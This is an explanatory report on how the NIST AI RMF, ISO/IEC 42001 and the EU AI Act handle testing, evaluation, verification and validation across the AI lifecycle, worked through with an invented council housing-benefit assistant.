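# Testing, Evaluation and Feedback Across the Lifecycle in AI Risk Management Frameworks

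## What risk management frameworks ask of AI products

A risk management framework for artificial intelligence (AI) is a document that describes how an organisation should find, judge and reduce the harm its AI products could do. Government agencies, standards bodies and legislatures have all written such frameworks, and they largely agree that an organisation should test a product before release, watch it while people use it, and change the design based on what it learns.

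The example here is an invented product, a housing benefit assistant. A software company (the developer) builds it around a language model rented from a larger firm and sells it to city councils. The councils are the deployers, meaning the organisations that run it on real cases. Residents type questions on the council's website, and the assistant looks up the benefit rules, writes an answer and passes hard cases to a human adviser.

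### Risk, risk tolerance and residual risk

The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the likelihood of a harm and its severity. Similarly, *AI RMF Core* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends that organisations record the likelihood and magnitude of every impact they identify, including good ones.

Where people can count the harm, they can estimate a risk by multiplying its likelihood by its severity. Suppose 1,000 residents who qualify for housing benefit ask the assistant about their eligibility each month, and it wrongly tells 2% of them, or 20 people, that they don't qualify. If a quarter of them believe the answer and never apply, five households a month lose a benefit worth perhaps €300 a month each. The assistant may also give 100 residents the wrong opening hours for the benefits office. This error is far more common,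 but each case causes only a wasted trip, so the council should worry more about the wrong answers on eligibility.

Multiplying likelihood by severity works less well for rare disasters. A security flaw with a 1% chance per year of exposing 50,000 residents' records has an expected exposure of 500 records a year, but in any given year the council would have either no records exposed or all 50,000. Many organisations therefore rate likelihood and severity separately and place each risk on a grid with one on each axis.

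Residual risk is the risk that remains after an organisation has applied its safeguards. If a human adviser checks every negative answer and catches four out of five wrong refusals, the number of households wrongly deterred falls from five a month to one. Risk tolerance is the amount of risk an organisation has decided to accept. If a council had set its limit at one wrongly deterred household per quarter, one a month would exceed it, and the council would have to add a safeguard or keep the product off its website.

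NIST combines these ideas in a single test for release. The developer or deployer should show that the system is safe, that its residual risk is within the organisation's tolerance, and that it can fail safely when asked questions beyond its knowledge. NIST does not prescribe a figure for that tolerance, so another council with a looser limit could release the same assistant, with the same error rate, and still follow the guidance. The organisation's leaders set the limit, and testing can only show whether the system is within it.

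### The system, the model and the lifecycle

An AI model is the trained program that turns an input into an output. An AI system is the whole product in use, made up of the model, other software, data, the interface and the people who operate it. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) formally defines an AI system more narrowly as an engineered or machine-based system that generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives. But it also calls these systems "socio-technical" because risks also arise from who operates a system and the social setting in which they operate it.

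The distinction matters for testing because a test of the model alone would miss faults outside it. Two councils can run the benefit assistant on the same model and get different error rates because one keeps its rules file up to date and the other still has last year's income limits in it.

The lifecycle is the sequence of stages that a product passes through: design, data collection, development, release, operation, change and retirement. For the assistant, design determines whether it may tell a resident "you do not qualify". Data collection gathers the benefit rules and past questions, and development joins them to the model. Release makes the product available to residents, and operation is the long period of ordinary use that follows. Change covers a new model version or an amended benefit law, either of which can return the product to an earlier stage. Retirement also carries risk,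 because the council must decide what happens to stored conversations and may find that its staff have forgotten how to answer the questions themselves.

Problems carry over from one stage of the lifecycle to another, often unnoticed. NIST observes that the people in charge of one stage frequently cannot see or control the others. For example, the firm that supplies a council's language model may change it, and the council may learn of the change only when the system gives odd answers. The frameworks therefore stress repeated testing, since a test result describes the system only as it was when tested.

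### Voluntary guidance: the NIST framework

NIST released version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) on 26 January 2023. Congress ordered the work in a 2020 law, but NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes the framework as voluntary. It covers every sector, and it can become binding indirectly, for example when a buyer writes it into a contract.

The framework has four functions. Govern covers deciding who is accountable for AI risk, under what policies, and how much risk the organisation will accept. Map involves writing down what a system is for, who will use it and whom it could help or harm. Measure involves testing and tracking the risks identified under Map, before release and regularly in operation. Manage involves ranking those risks, choosing a response to each and giving people the time and money to carry it out.

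The functions contain 72 short statements of outcomes, which NIST calls subcategories. They range from an inventory of the organisation's AI systems to a record of the test sets and tools that staff used in test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). NIST warns against treating them as a checklist. Organisations may choose the ones that suit their resources and take them in almost any order, though most will begin with Govern and then move to Map.

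NIST recommends ending Map with an initial decision on whether to go ahead at all, so a council could conclude before any testing that a better-staffed telephone line would serve residents more safely than an assistant. Under Measure, NIST also recommends that staff write down the risks they will not or cannot measure. For the assistant, one such risk might be that residents read a discouraging answer, close the page and never contact the council again.

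Because the NIST framework is flexible, an organisation can say it follows the framework whether it has worked through all 72 outcomes or chosen five. An outsider cannot tell which without seeing the records.

Version 1.0 of the framework is still current, but NIST is revising it. NIST reports that the White House AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 instructed it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. By early December 2026, NIST had not published a revised version. The instruction applies most clearly to a category of Govern about diversity in the workforce and in the teams that make risk decisions. It does not list the provisions on testing and monitoring, so these may well survive, though nobody outside the agency can be sure until a draft appears. In July 2024 NIST also published a companion document on generative AI, and in April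 2026 it published a concept note for another on critical infrastructure such as power and water.

US federal documents now often call AI "super intelligence" or "SI". An executive order of 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directs federal agencies to use these terms in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". As Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?*, the order applies to websites, reports and other nonstatutory documents, but it doesn't change the legal definition of AI or require agencies to rewrite older texts. NIST's 2017 topic page on AI is now titled *Super intelligence* but still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator, uses "SI" in its framework for bank examiners, OCC (2026), which covers banks' use of the technology in lending decisions,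 fraud detection and customer service. Other agencies were still writing "AI" in December, as Giella reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). In these documents, SI means ordinary AI, not superintelligence in the older sense of a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities.

### A management-system standard: ISO/IEC 42001

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It is a management-system standard, so its requirements concern how an organisation runs its AI work. ISO's standards for quality (ISO 9001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001) follow the same pattern.

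An organisation that adopts the standard writes an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks and impacts of its AI systems and chooses safeguards. It then audits itself periodically, reports the results to top management and corrects any problems. The wording is firmer than NIST's because these are requirements, and an outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets them.

Adopting this standard is also voluntary unless a contract or law requires it. It sets no accuracy threshold for any product. Even if the assistant's developer were certified for sound management of its AI work, a council would still need separate evidence of how often the assistant gives wrong answers about housing benefit.

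### Law: the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its heaviest duties fall on two groups of "high-risk" systems. The first covers AI systems that are either products or safety components of products, where the product is regulated by a law listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices, and needs an independent assessment. The second covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits.

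The developer of a high-risk system, whom the Act calls the provider, must manage risks throughout the lifecycle, test the system before release, keep technical documentation, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The provider must also complete a conformity assessment, which shows whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and then carry out post-market monitoring by systematically collecting and analysing data on the product in use. Deployers have lighter duties, such as following the instructions for use. For most breaches, the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower maximum for smaller firms.

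Whether the benefit assistant is high-risk depends on what it does. Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits. This probably includes an assistant that tells a caseworker whether a particular resident qualifies, but probably not one that only explains the rules. The Act exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm. A developer who relies on that exemption must document the reasoning before release, and the authorities can ask to see it.

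The high-risk duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for the products in Annex I. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. The stated reason is that technical standards, guidance and national authorities were running late, which would have made compliance much more expensive.

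The developer can also keep selling a high-risk system without meeting the duties if it sold the first copy before they began. This exemption ends if the design changes significantly. For systems that public authorities are to use, it ends on 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. A high-risk version of the benefit assistant that went on sale in early 2027 could therefore be sold to new councils for three years under the old rules, but a major redesign in 2029 would bring in the full duties immediately. This gives the developer a reason to leave an old design alone, despite the advice to keep improving it.

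### The loop they share

For all their differences in force, the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act describe much the same cycle of work.

| Step | NIST AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 | EU AI Act (high-risk systems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the context | Map: purpose, users, people affected | Organisation's situation and the scope of its AI work | Intended purpose, known risks, foreseeable misuse |
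| Measure | Measure: tests before release | Risk and impact assessments | Tests against metrics and thresholds fixed in advance |
| Decide | Go/no-go decision; Manage: response to each risk | Choice of safeguards; managers accept the residual risk | Judgement that residual risk is acceptable; conformity assessment |
| Monitor | Measure: tests and tracking in operation | Monitoring, internal audit, management review | Post-market monitoring |
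| Revise | Return to Map and Measure; feedback into design | Corrective action and continual improvement | Regular review and updating of the risk management process |

One turn of the cycle for the benefit assistant might go as follows. The council and the developer set the context by recording that many users are in debt, that some read the local language poorly, and that a wrong refusal is the harm they most want to avoid. They measure the rate of wrong refusals at 2%. They decide against release because, even with an adviser checking the negative answers, the residual risk is one household a month and the council's limit is one a quarter. The developer then changes the assistant so that it never tells anyone they do not qualify and instead refers doubtful cases to the application form. In a second round of tests, the risk is below the limit, and the council puts the product on its website.

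In April the government raises the income limit for housing benefit. The assistant keeps quoting the old figure, and advisers notice several confused residents at the counter. The developer corrects the rules file within a day. The wider revision takes longer because nobody had listed a change in the law as a risk. The developer adds the new income limit to the test questions, and the council names an official who must report every rule change before it takes effect. The developer and the council then test the assistant again.

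## The difference between testing, evaluation, verification and validation

In everyday speech, "testing" an AI system can mean running it on a list of questions, checking it against a contract or watching people use it. Specialists use such words loosely too. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers and regulators run "capability evaluations" to decide whether a system is safe to release, while companies that adopt AI use the same phrase for checking whether a system can do a particular job. A council that asked for a capability evaluation of its benefit assistant could easily receive a safety assessment when it wanted to know whether the assistant could do its job.

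One attempt to fix the terms is NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan for an international standard on TEVV.

### The four definitions

| Term | Meaning | Kind of concept | Origin of the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Determining whether, or how far, something meets a documented set of criteria, using a documented method. The findings may be numbers or descriptions. | The general concept | No outside source cited |
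| Verification | Checking that what the developers built meets the specification they worked from | An evaluation with a particular goal | ISO 9000 |
| Validation | Checking that a product meets the requirements of its intended use | An evaluation with a particular goal | ISO 9000 |
| Testing | Measuring one or more characteristics by a strictly specified, repeatable procedure | One method of evaluation among several | ISO 17000 family |

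ISO 9000 defines the vocabulary of quality management, and the ISO 17000 family covers the work of laboratories, inspectors and certifiers. NIST borrowed terms from both because it wants them to mean the same thing in AI as in medicine, manufacturing and nuclear energy, where regulations already use them.

Verification and validation differ in what the evaluator wants to know. Testing is one of several methods that can serve either purpose, so the four terms are not steps in a sequence. For example, an evaluator might interview users to learn what they need and then run a benchmark (a standard set of tasks) to see whether the system provides it. Engineers can also verify some software through formal verification, a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. NIST notes that this is generally not achievable for large AI models, so evaluations of them tend to produce likelihoods.

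Verification and validation also require different knowledge. Anyone who has the specification and access to the product can verify it. To validate it, they must also know who will use it, for what and under what conditions. The developer of the benefit assistant understands the software but may never have met a resident who is behind on the rent. The council's staff meet such residents daily but cannot inspect the model. This is one reason for a buyer to validate a product locally.

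These definitions are still provisional. The outline is part of NIST's Zero Drafts project, in which NIST writes preliminary standards and hands them to the bodies that issue formal ones. NIST took comments on the outline until 12 September 2025, and its *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026) reported in March that staff were turning the project's outlines into full text. On 30 July 2026, the project page still had only the outline on TEVV, although NIST had released a full draft on the project's other topic, documentation, that month. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* said the agency expected its consortium of outside organisations, which has a task group for the TEVV draft, to resume work in August. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), released in August, is a separate draft.

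NIST will submit the finished draft to the committee that represents the United States in ISO and IEC's joint work on AI, and the draft could still change a good deal after that. If the international committee takes it up, NIST will have no more say over the wording than any other contributor.

### The benefit assistant under each definition

Suppose the specification in the council's contract requires the assistant to answer at least 98% of a fixed set of 500 questions correctly and to delete every conversation after 30 days.

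The developer asks the assistant the 500 questions, and two benefits officers mark the answers against the official rules. They accept 492, or 98.4%. This is a test because the procedure is fixed and others could repeat it. An engineer then reads the deletion settings and confirms that conversations are deleted on schedule. This is an inspection rather than a test. The assistant meets both requirements, so it passes verification.

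The council next invites 40 residents to try the assistant with a made-up case in which a tenant's rent has gone up. They ask how long the tenant has to claim, and the assistant correctly replies that the council must receive the form within one month of the change. Each resident then writes down the last safe day to post it. Eleven write a day that is too late, some because they counted the month from the day of the conversation and others because they assumed that a form posted on the final day would be in time. The assistant fails validation despite its correct answer, because in real life these residents would have missed the deadline and lost money.

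Writing down the date was also a test, because the council set the procedure and counted the errors. When staff later interviewed the eleven residents to learn how they had understood the answer, the staff were evaluating the assistant but not testing it.

The specification was at fault because it required correct answers but not answers that a worried reader could act on. The developer therefore adds a requirement that the assistant ask when the rent changed and reply with a calendar date, and then has to verify the new version because it could calculate the date incorrectly.

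A product can also fail verification and pass validation. If the contract had limited answers to 80 words, and the assistant's answers averaged 95 words but every resident wrote down a safe date, the developer would have breached a requirement that nobody needed, and the sensible response would be to change the contract.

### Reliability and validity

Validation concerns a product, but validity is a property of a measurement and the conclusion someone draws from it. NIST plans to define validity in the standard alongside reliability, which is the consistency of a measurement.

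The developer can check reliability by asking the same 500 questions again on another day. Language models often word their answers differently each time, so the score may change. Scores of 492, 490 and 493 would suggest a reliable test, while 492, 455 and 480 would not. The two officers should also mark the same answers separately and compare their marks. In its comments on the outline, Hugging Face (2025), which hosts AI models and datasets, asked NIST to include both kinds of check, along with confidence intervals.

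A confidence interval shows how much a score could vary with the choice of questions. If the developer had drawn the 500 questions at random from everything residents ask, a score of 98.4% would give a 95% confidence interval of about 97% to 99% for the share of all questions the assistant answers correctly. The assistant would have passed on this sample, but the council could not be sure that the true share is at least 98%.

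A measurement's validity depends on the claim someone bases on it. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) applies ideas from psychological testing to AI. It advises evaluators to state that claim explicitly and decide whether it concerns a criterion (a directly observable outcome, such as a correct answer) or a construct (an abstract quality, such as understanding).

The 98.4% score is good evidence that the assistant can answer those 500 questions. It is evidence about residents' questions in general only if the 500 resemble them, and they may not if the developer wrote them in tidy official language. The score is even weaker evidence that the assistant understands benefit law. To support that claim, the developer would have to show that the score stays about as high when the same problems are presented in a different form. Hugging Face suggests changing multiple-choice questions to fill-in-the-blank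 ones, or reordering the options.

NUS's *Current LLM evaluations do not sufficiently measure all we need* explains that a measurement must be reliable to be valid, but reliability doesn't guarantee validity. Suppose the developer's engineers have seen the 500 questions and adjusted the assistant until it answered them. The score will be the same every day, but it will be a poor measure of how the assistant handles new questions.

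Researchers call it contamination when test questions leak into a model's training data. A similar problem occurs when a system that can search the web finds the answers there. Hugging Face cites an analysis in which about 3% of benchmark questions were retrievable from public sources, and performance dropped by 15% (presumably on those questions) once the researchers removed the leak. Hugging Face also warns of saturation, where the best systems all score near the maximum and the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them.

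Reliability and validity can conflict. NIST gives the example of user satisfaction, which an evaluator can measure through narrow metrics that a computer collects or through broad survey questions. The narrow metrics will probably be more consistent. But if the council counts only how many residents click a thumbs-up button, it will record the eleven who misread the deadline as satisfied. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) draws on older safety fields to argue that evaluators should focus on real-world performance and keep refining their measures. The council could do this by adding the exercise with the posting date to its regular tests.

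### Why a model's score is not evidence about the whole system

NIST uses security as its example of a measurement that fails to capture what it was meant to measure. An organisation that wants to know whether an AI system is secure but examines only the model will overlook the infrastructure around it. The benefit assistant's model might earn an accurate perfect score by refusing every attempt to trick it into revealing confidential information, but the system would still be insecure if the database of residents' conversations were protected only by a default password.

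Testing a model alone can also overstate its risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) points out that developers usually add safeguards when they build a model into a product, so the product often behaves differently from the model. A model that gives reckless debt advice when tested alone may never do so inside an assistant that blocks the subject. The forum, a non-profit supported by the AI industry, adds that evaluators can meaningfully assess some risks only in the finished application. It criticised NIST for using "model" and "system" in the outline without defining them.

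Combining the scores of the parts doesn't solve the problem either, so the developer has to test the assembled assistant. Suppose the assistant's search component finds the right benefit rule for 93% of questions, and the model answers correctly 99% of the time when it has the right rule. If a wrong rule always produces a wrong answer, the assistant should be right about 92% of the time (0.93 × 0.99). But the developer may have measured the 99% on short, clear rules, while the search component may often return long ones with exceptions. NIST warns that such interactions make it hard to evaluate AI systems piece by piece, the way engineers evaluate ordinary software.

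Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) observes that a large share of evaluation research has focused on models, even though people use AI through applications. A published model score can help the developer decide which model to rent, but the council can't use it to work out how many residents will get the right answer.

### Cases that strain the definitions

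Validation requires an intended use, and a general-purpose model doesn't have just one. The Frontier Model Forum contrasts such a model with a program that looks for pneumonia in X-rays. The X-ray program takes one kind of image and gives one kind of answer, and experts understand its risks well, so evaluators can fairly easily decide what to check. A general-purpose model accepts almost any request, and nobody can list in advance everything it can do.

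Under NIST's definitions, the firm that makes a general-purpose model can still verify it against a specification, and each deployer can validate it for its own use, as the council would for benefit advice. This division of labour leaves out misuse, such as planning a cyberattack, because misuse isn't part of any deployer's intended use. Some AI developers have filled the gap with "frontier AI frameworks", for which they identify who might use a model to cause severe harm, for example in biology or cybersecurity, and design tests around those threats. The forum also recommends measuring marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with other tools.

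The forum wants NIST to add separate guidance for general-purpose models based on such practices. Its member firms helped develop them, which is a reason for NIST to consult other experts too, but the gap the forum identified is real. Threat modelling gives evaluators criteria for models with no single intended use, though only for harms that someone has anticipated.

The council might want the assistant to treat residents with dignity, a quality that nobody can turn into a measurable criterion. NIST accepts that some requirements can't be made precise enough to verify, and that evaluation may never fully settle heavily debated matters such as ethical behaviour. Its definition of evaluation allows for descriptive findings, however, so the council can interview residents and have two people read a sample of conversations. This takes longer than a test, and the results depend more on who asks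 the questions. It is still better than counting how often the assistant writes "please", because that count, though repeatable, would miss a courteous answer implying that the resident is a cheat. But the council shouldn't make dignity a pass-or-fail item in the contract, because the two sides would have no agreed way to tell whether the developer had delivered it.

Systems and their surroundings also change after an evaluation. When the income limit rose in April, the assistant still met its specification, which contained the old limit, but was no longer fit for use. NIST therefore regards evaluation results as time-bound. It wants evaluators to document how far their findings will hold as conditions change, and to plan for repeated or continuous evaluation where the purpose requires it.

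Even a stable system with one clear purpose has too many possible inputs to test them all. If eligibility for housing benefit depends on 12 yes-or-no facts about a household, there are 4,096 combinations. Five languages bring the total to 20,480 cases, not counting the unexpected ways residents might phrase a question. Evaluators therefore have to choose a sample, and NIST concludes that some characteristics of systems built on large language models are probably impossible to establish with complete certainty. It recommends that evaluators report what they could not measure and why they prioritized some objectives over others.

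### Objections to the outline

TechNet (2025), a US association of technology executives, objected that NIST had left adversarial evaluation to an appendix. In this method, people or programs deliberately feed a system the inputs most likely to make it fail. TechNet wants it in the main text as a core step for high-risk systems, because it can uncover risks that standard tests miss. It also asks for guidance on "purple teaming", in which attackers and defenders work together so that the weaknesses the attackers find are repaired. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) wrote to NIST on the same day with eight recommendations, all of which also appear in TechNet's letter, so the two letters may reflect one line of thinking rather than two independent judgements.

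NIST has a fair defence for placing adversarial evaluation in the appendix, because it put nearly all methods there on the grounds that they are diverse and some are immature. In its March 2026 presentation, NIST also reported that another set of international standards on AI testing, the ISO/IEC 42119 series, includes two parts on red teaming. The immaturity argument is less convincing, because NIST listed TEVV methods and metrics in the same presentation among the topics that are urgently needed and ready for standardisation.

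TechNet makes a better point about the definitions. It asks NIST to distinguish assurance, which confirms that a system meets its stated requirements, from adversarial discovery, which looks for unknown flaws. For example, a security expert might spend a day trying to make the benefit assistant reveal another resident's rent arrears, basing each new trick on the last answer. This isn't testing in NIST's sense, since nobody could repeat it exactly, but it can count as evaluation if the expert documents the goal and the method. The council could complete both verification and validation without anyone having attacked the assistant, and it would not learn from the four terms that it had missed this step. NIST could add TechNet's distinction without moving any methods out of the appendix.

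TechNet also wants a library of mathematically defined metrics for qualities such as fairness and robustness, so that buyers can compare products. But NIST's *SI measurement and evaluation* page notes that the right way to measure a component can change with the context. TechNet allows for this by letting organisations pick the metrics that suit them, but two councils that pick different measures of fairness still can't compare their results.

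Hugging Face objects that AI evaluation is broader than TEVV. It lists five other approaches: benchmarking, safety-focused evaluation, measuring underlying abilities, open-ended exploration and studies of real-world impact. It wants NIST to explain where TEVV fits among them. The list comes from the survey by Burden and colleagues, who sorted more than 125 papers into six "paradigms", or research traditions with their own goals and methods. They describe the paradigms as their attempt to map the field rather than as fixed categories.

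Part of this disagreement is about words. The survey uses TEVV as the name of one research tradition, while NIST uses it for the whole activity and counts benchmarks and interviews among its methods. Most of what Hugging Face lists would therefore fit NIST's definition of evaluation. Open-ended exploration fits less well because NIST's definition starts from documented criteria, and researchers who probe a system for behaviour that nobody predicted can't easily write those down beforehand. Burden and colleagues define evaluation more loosely, as measuring and anticipating how AI systems behave and affect society in order to inform decisions about their use. Under that definition, the security expert's day of improvised attacks would count as evaluation even if the expert had begun with no criteria.

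## Which tests belong at which stage, and who runs them

An organisation also has to decide when to run each evaluation and who should run it. *Appendix A* of NIST's AI RMF, which describes the jobs of everyone involved with an AI system, assigns TEVV tasks to the design, development, deployment and operation stages.

### The tasks at each stage

At the design stage, evaluators begin planning the later tests and check whether the assumptions behind the system, its data and its measurements fit the setting where people will use it. For example, the developer of the benefit assistant might assume that the council's archive of website enquiries shows what residents ask. But people who struggle with the website tend to telephone instead, so the archive would leave out many of the residents most likely to misread an answer. If an evaluator notices this early, the developer can add questions from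 the telephone line before anyone relies on a score.

During development, the main task is to validate the model. The assistant's developer rents its model, so it would compare several models on benefit questions and record why it chose one. An average score can hide a serious weakness, so NIST's *Measure*, a chapter of the online Playbook that accompanies the framework, suggests separate results for groups such as age groups and regions. The assistant answered 492 of its 500 questions correctly, but suppose 40 of the 500 were in the city's second language and five of the eight errors were among them. The assistant would then be right 99.3% of the time in the main language and only 87.5% in the other.

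At release, evaluators test the assembled system where it will run. They check that it works with the organisation's other software, that people can use it and that it meets legal and ethical requirements. The council would check whether the assistant passes hard cases to an adviser and what it tells residents when the advice line is closed at night. The Playbook suggests testing prototypes with users early and continuously, so the council can invite residents to try the assistant before this stage.

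Once the system is in operation, evaluators keep testing it and looking for behaviour that nobody saw before release. Subject experts periodically adjust the model, and staff track and correct reported errors.

NIST does not tie its subcategories to particular stages, so the table below places each one at the stage that best fits its wording. The last column names a record that the developer or the council could produce for the benefit assistant.

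| Stage | Subcategory | Task | Possible record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Map 2.3 | Plan the experiments, data and measures | Test plan, with reasons for the choice of questions |
| All stages | Measure 2.1 | Document test sets, metrics and tools | The 500 questions, marking rules and software versions |
| Development | Measure 2.9 | Explain, validate and document the model | Comparison of candidate models and their weaknesses |
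| Development | Measure 2.11 | Evaluate fairness and bias | Error rates by language and type of household |
| Development | Measure 2.12 | Assess environmental impact | Estimate of electricity use per 1,000 conversations |
| Release | Measure 2.2 | Protect people who take part in tests, and choose participants who represent the users | Consent forms and a profile of the 40 residents |
| Release | Measure 2.3 | Measure performance in conditions like those of real use | Results of the exercise with the posting date |
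| Release | Measure 2.5 | Show that the system is valid and reliable | Validation report, with a list of untested situations |
| Release and operation | Measure 2.6 | Evaluate safety, including safe failure | Rate of wrong refusals beside the council's limit |
| Release and operation | Measure 2.7 | Evaluate security and resilience | Report on attempts to extract other residents' data |
| Release and operation | Measure 2.8 | Examine risks to transparency and accountability | List of who answers for each kind of error |
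| Release and operation | Measure 2.10 | Examine privacy risk | Privacy assessment of stored conversations |
| Operation | Measure 2.4 | Monitor the system and its components in use | Log of errors and of changes to the rules file |
| Operation | Measure 2.13 | Evaluate whether the tests themselves work | List of real errors that the tests missed |

Measure 2.13 covers evaluating the tests themselves. If advisers found twelve kinds of wrong answer in a quarter and the 500 questions covered only three of them, the developer would know to improve the test as well as the assistant. The Playbook also suggests recording which metrics the evaluators considered but did not use, so a buyer could see whether the developer had dropped one on which the assistant scored poorly.

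### Testing under the AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001

Article 9 of the EU AI Act has fewer instructions on testing than the NIST framework, but they will be binding once the high-risk duties apply. The provider must test a high-risk system at suitable points during development, and always before putting it on the market or into service. Testing is meant to find the right safeguards and to make sure the system performs consistently for its intended purpose and meets the Act's requirements.

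The provider must also test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" it defined beforehand. A probabilistic threshold is a limit expressed as a likelihood. For instance, the assistant's developer might require 95% confidence that the assistant wrongly refuses fewer than 1% of eligible residents. It could meet this threshold by testing 300 randomly chosen cases without a wrong refusal, because a system with a true error rate of 1% would make no errors in 300 cases only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). If the developer chose the threshold after seeing the results, it could pick one the assistant had already passed.

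ISO/IEC 42001 covers testing in an annex of controls, which are safeguards that an organisation adopts or gives written reasons for leaving out. The control on verification and validation requires the organisation to define and document its methods and the criteria for using them. The control on release requires a plan and a check before release that the system meets its requirements. The control on operation covers performance monitoring, repairs, updates and support.

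| Activity | NIST AI RMF | EU AI Act, Article 9 | ISO/IEC 42001 controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking data before development | Yes (Map 2.3) | Silent, but Article 10 covers data | Yes, including quality and origin |
| Testing during development | Yes | Yes, as appropriate | Yes |
| Testing before release | Yes | Always | Yes |
| Fixing thresholds in advance | The Playbook suggests acceptable limits | Yes | Criteria, but no mention of probabilities |
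| Testing in realistic conditions | Yes (Measure 2.3) | Optional | Silent |
| Repeating tests in operation | Yes | Silent, but Article 72 requires monitoring | Performance monitoring |
| Separating testers from builders | Yes, as best practice | Silent | Silent |

The three frameworks agree most closely on testing before release, but differ most on who should do it. ISO/IEC 42001 requires impartial internal auditors, but they need not test the product. Under Article 9, the provider's own engineers could be the only testers. For most of the sensitive uses in Annex III, including decisions about public benefits, the provider also carries out its own conformity assessment. The developer could therefore lawfully supply a council with a high-risk version of the benefit assistant that no one else had tested.

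### Pre-deployment testing of generative AI

NIST's July 2024 companion document is a "profile" that adapts the general framework to generative AI. It focuses on governance, the origin of digital content, pre-deployment testing and the disclosure of incidents.

The profile also criticizes existing testing methods. Developers had been promoting their models' scores on professional licensing exams and other tests designed for people. NIST points out that these scores do not guarantee that a model is valid or reliable in the same field. A model that has passed a bar exam may still misread a council's rules on housing benefit. NIST also warns that attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules may not measure reliability systematically, and that laboratory tests can differ from real use.

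The profile advises organisations not to generalise from narrow or anecdotal tests. It recommends red teaming (adversarial evaluation) and trials that collect feedback from users and the public. It is also stricter than the framework on independence, advising that the people who run such exercises should not be directly involved in developing the same model.

NIST expected to revise the profile but has kept the 2024 version. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had called for the document. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025 but did not withdraw the profile. NIST lists no later version on its framework page. A February 2026 update to *NIST Releases Groundbreaking Framework for Managing Risks in Generative AI* (Werner, 2024) also describes the July 2024 text as authoritative.

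### Separating builders from testers

NIST says independent review can make tests more effective and reduce bias and conflicts of interest. A developer with a release date has a reason to look less thoroughly for faults. Even a conscientious engineer tends to test the situations they thought of while building the system, so they can miss a problem in testing that they also missed while building.

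NIST is less consistent about which roles to separate. NIST's *Audience* (2023) recommends separating the people who build and use a model from those who verify and validate it. Ideally, under *Appendix A*, those who verify and validate are also separate from those who test and evaluate. That advice is hard to follow under the definitions NIST proposed in 2025, which make testing one way to verify or validate a product. Measure 1.3 is less strict. It calls for involving internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, independent assessors, or both, so a developer could meet it by using an engineer from another of its own teams.

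Independence therefore comes in degrees. IEEE 1012, an engineering standard on verification and validation that the Playbook cites, distinguishes three kinds. Testers have technical independence if they did not help build the system and form their own view of the problem. They have managerial independence if they report to someone outside the development team and decide for themselves what to test, and financial independence if the development team does not control their budget.

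A testing department inside the developer's company might have all three and still depend on a company that wants to sell the assistant. A consultancy that the developer hires is more independent but may hope for more work. If several councils hired the consultancy together, it would have less reason to please the developer, but councils that had already announced a launch date might also want favourable results.

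Outside testers can also lack access and knowledge. The developer's engineers can read the logs and see which benefit rule the search component found. A consultancy that sees only the chat window can report a wrong answer but may be unable to explain it. It may also know too little about housing benefit to recognise a subtle error. NIST suggests that subject experts help interpret test findings and work with product teams to match the tests to real conditions. The council could lend the consultancy two benefits officers who had no part in designing the assistant, and the developer could give the testers access to its logs.

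Testers also need authority. The Playbook advises organisations to check that their testers have enough independence, resources and "stature" to do the job. A junior analyst's independence from the development team is of little use if managers can ignore the analyst's report.

### Bank model validation

Banks have long dealt with this problem because they use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and how much money to hold against losses. In April 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued guidance (SR 11-7 at the Federal Reserve) on managing the risk that such models are wrong or that staff misuse them.

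The guidance divided validation into three parts. Validators examined the reasoning behind a model, monitored whether it still worked as intended, and compared its predictions with what happened. If a model predicted that 3% of a group of borrowers would default and 5% did, validators had to find out why.

The aim was "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the incentive, competence and influence to get a model changed. Validators were generally supposed to be people who had not built the model, did not use it and had no stake in whether it was found valid. But developers could do some of the validation work if an independent party reviewed it critically. The bank could then use the developers' knowledge without letting them judge their own work.

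In their 2011 guidance, the regulators regarded separate reporting lines as helpful, but they judged the independence of validation by what the validators did and achieved. RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance vendor, overstates this a little when it describes the guidance as demanding "structural independence."

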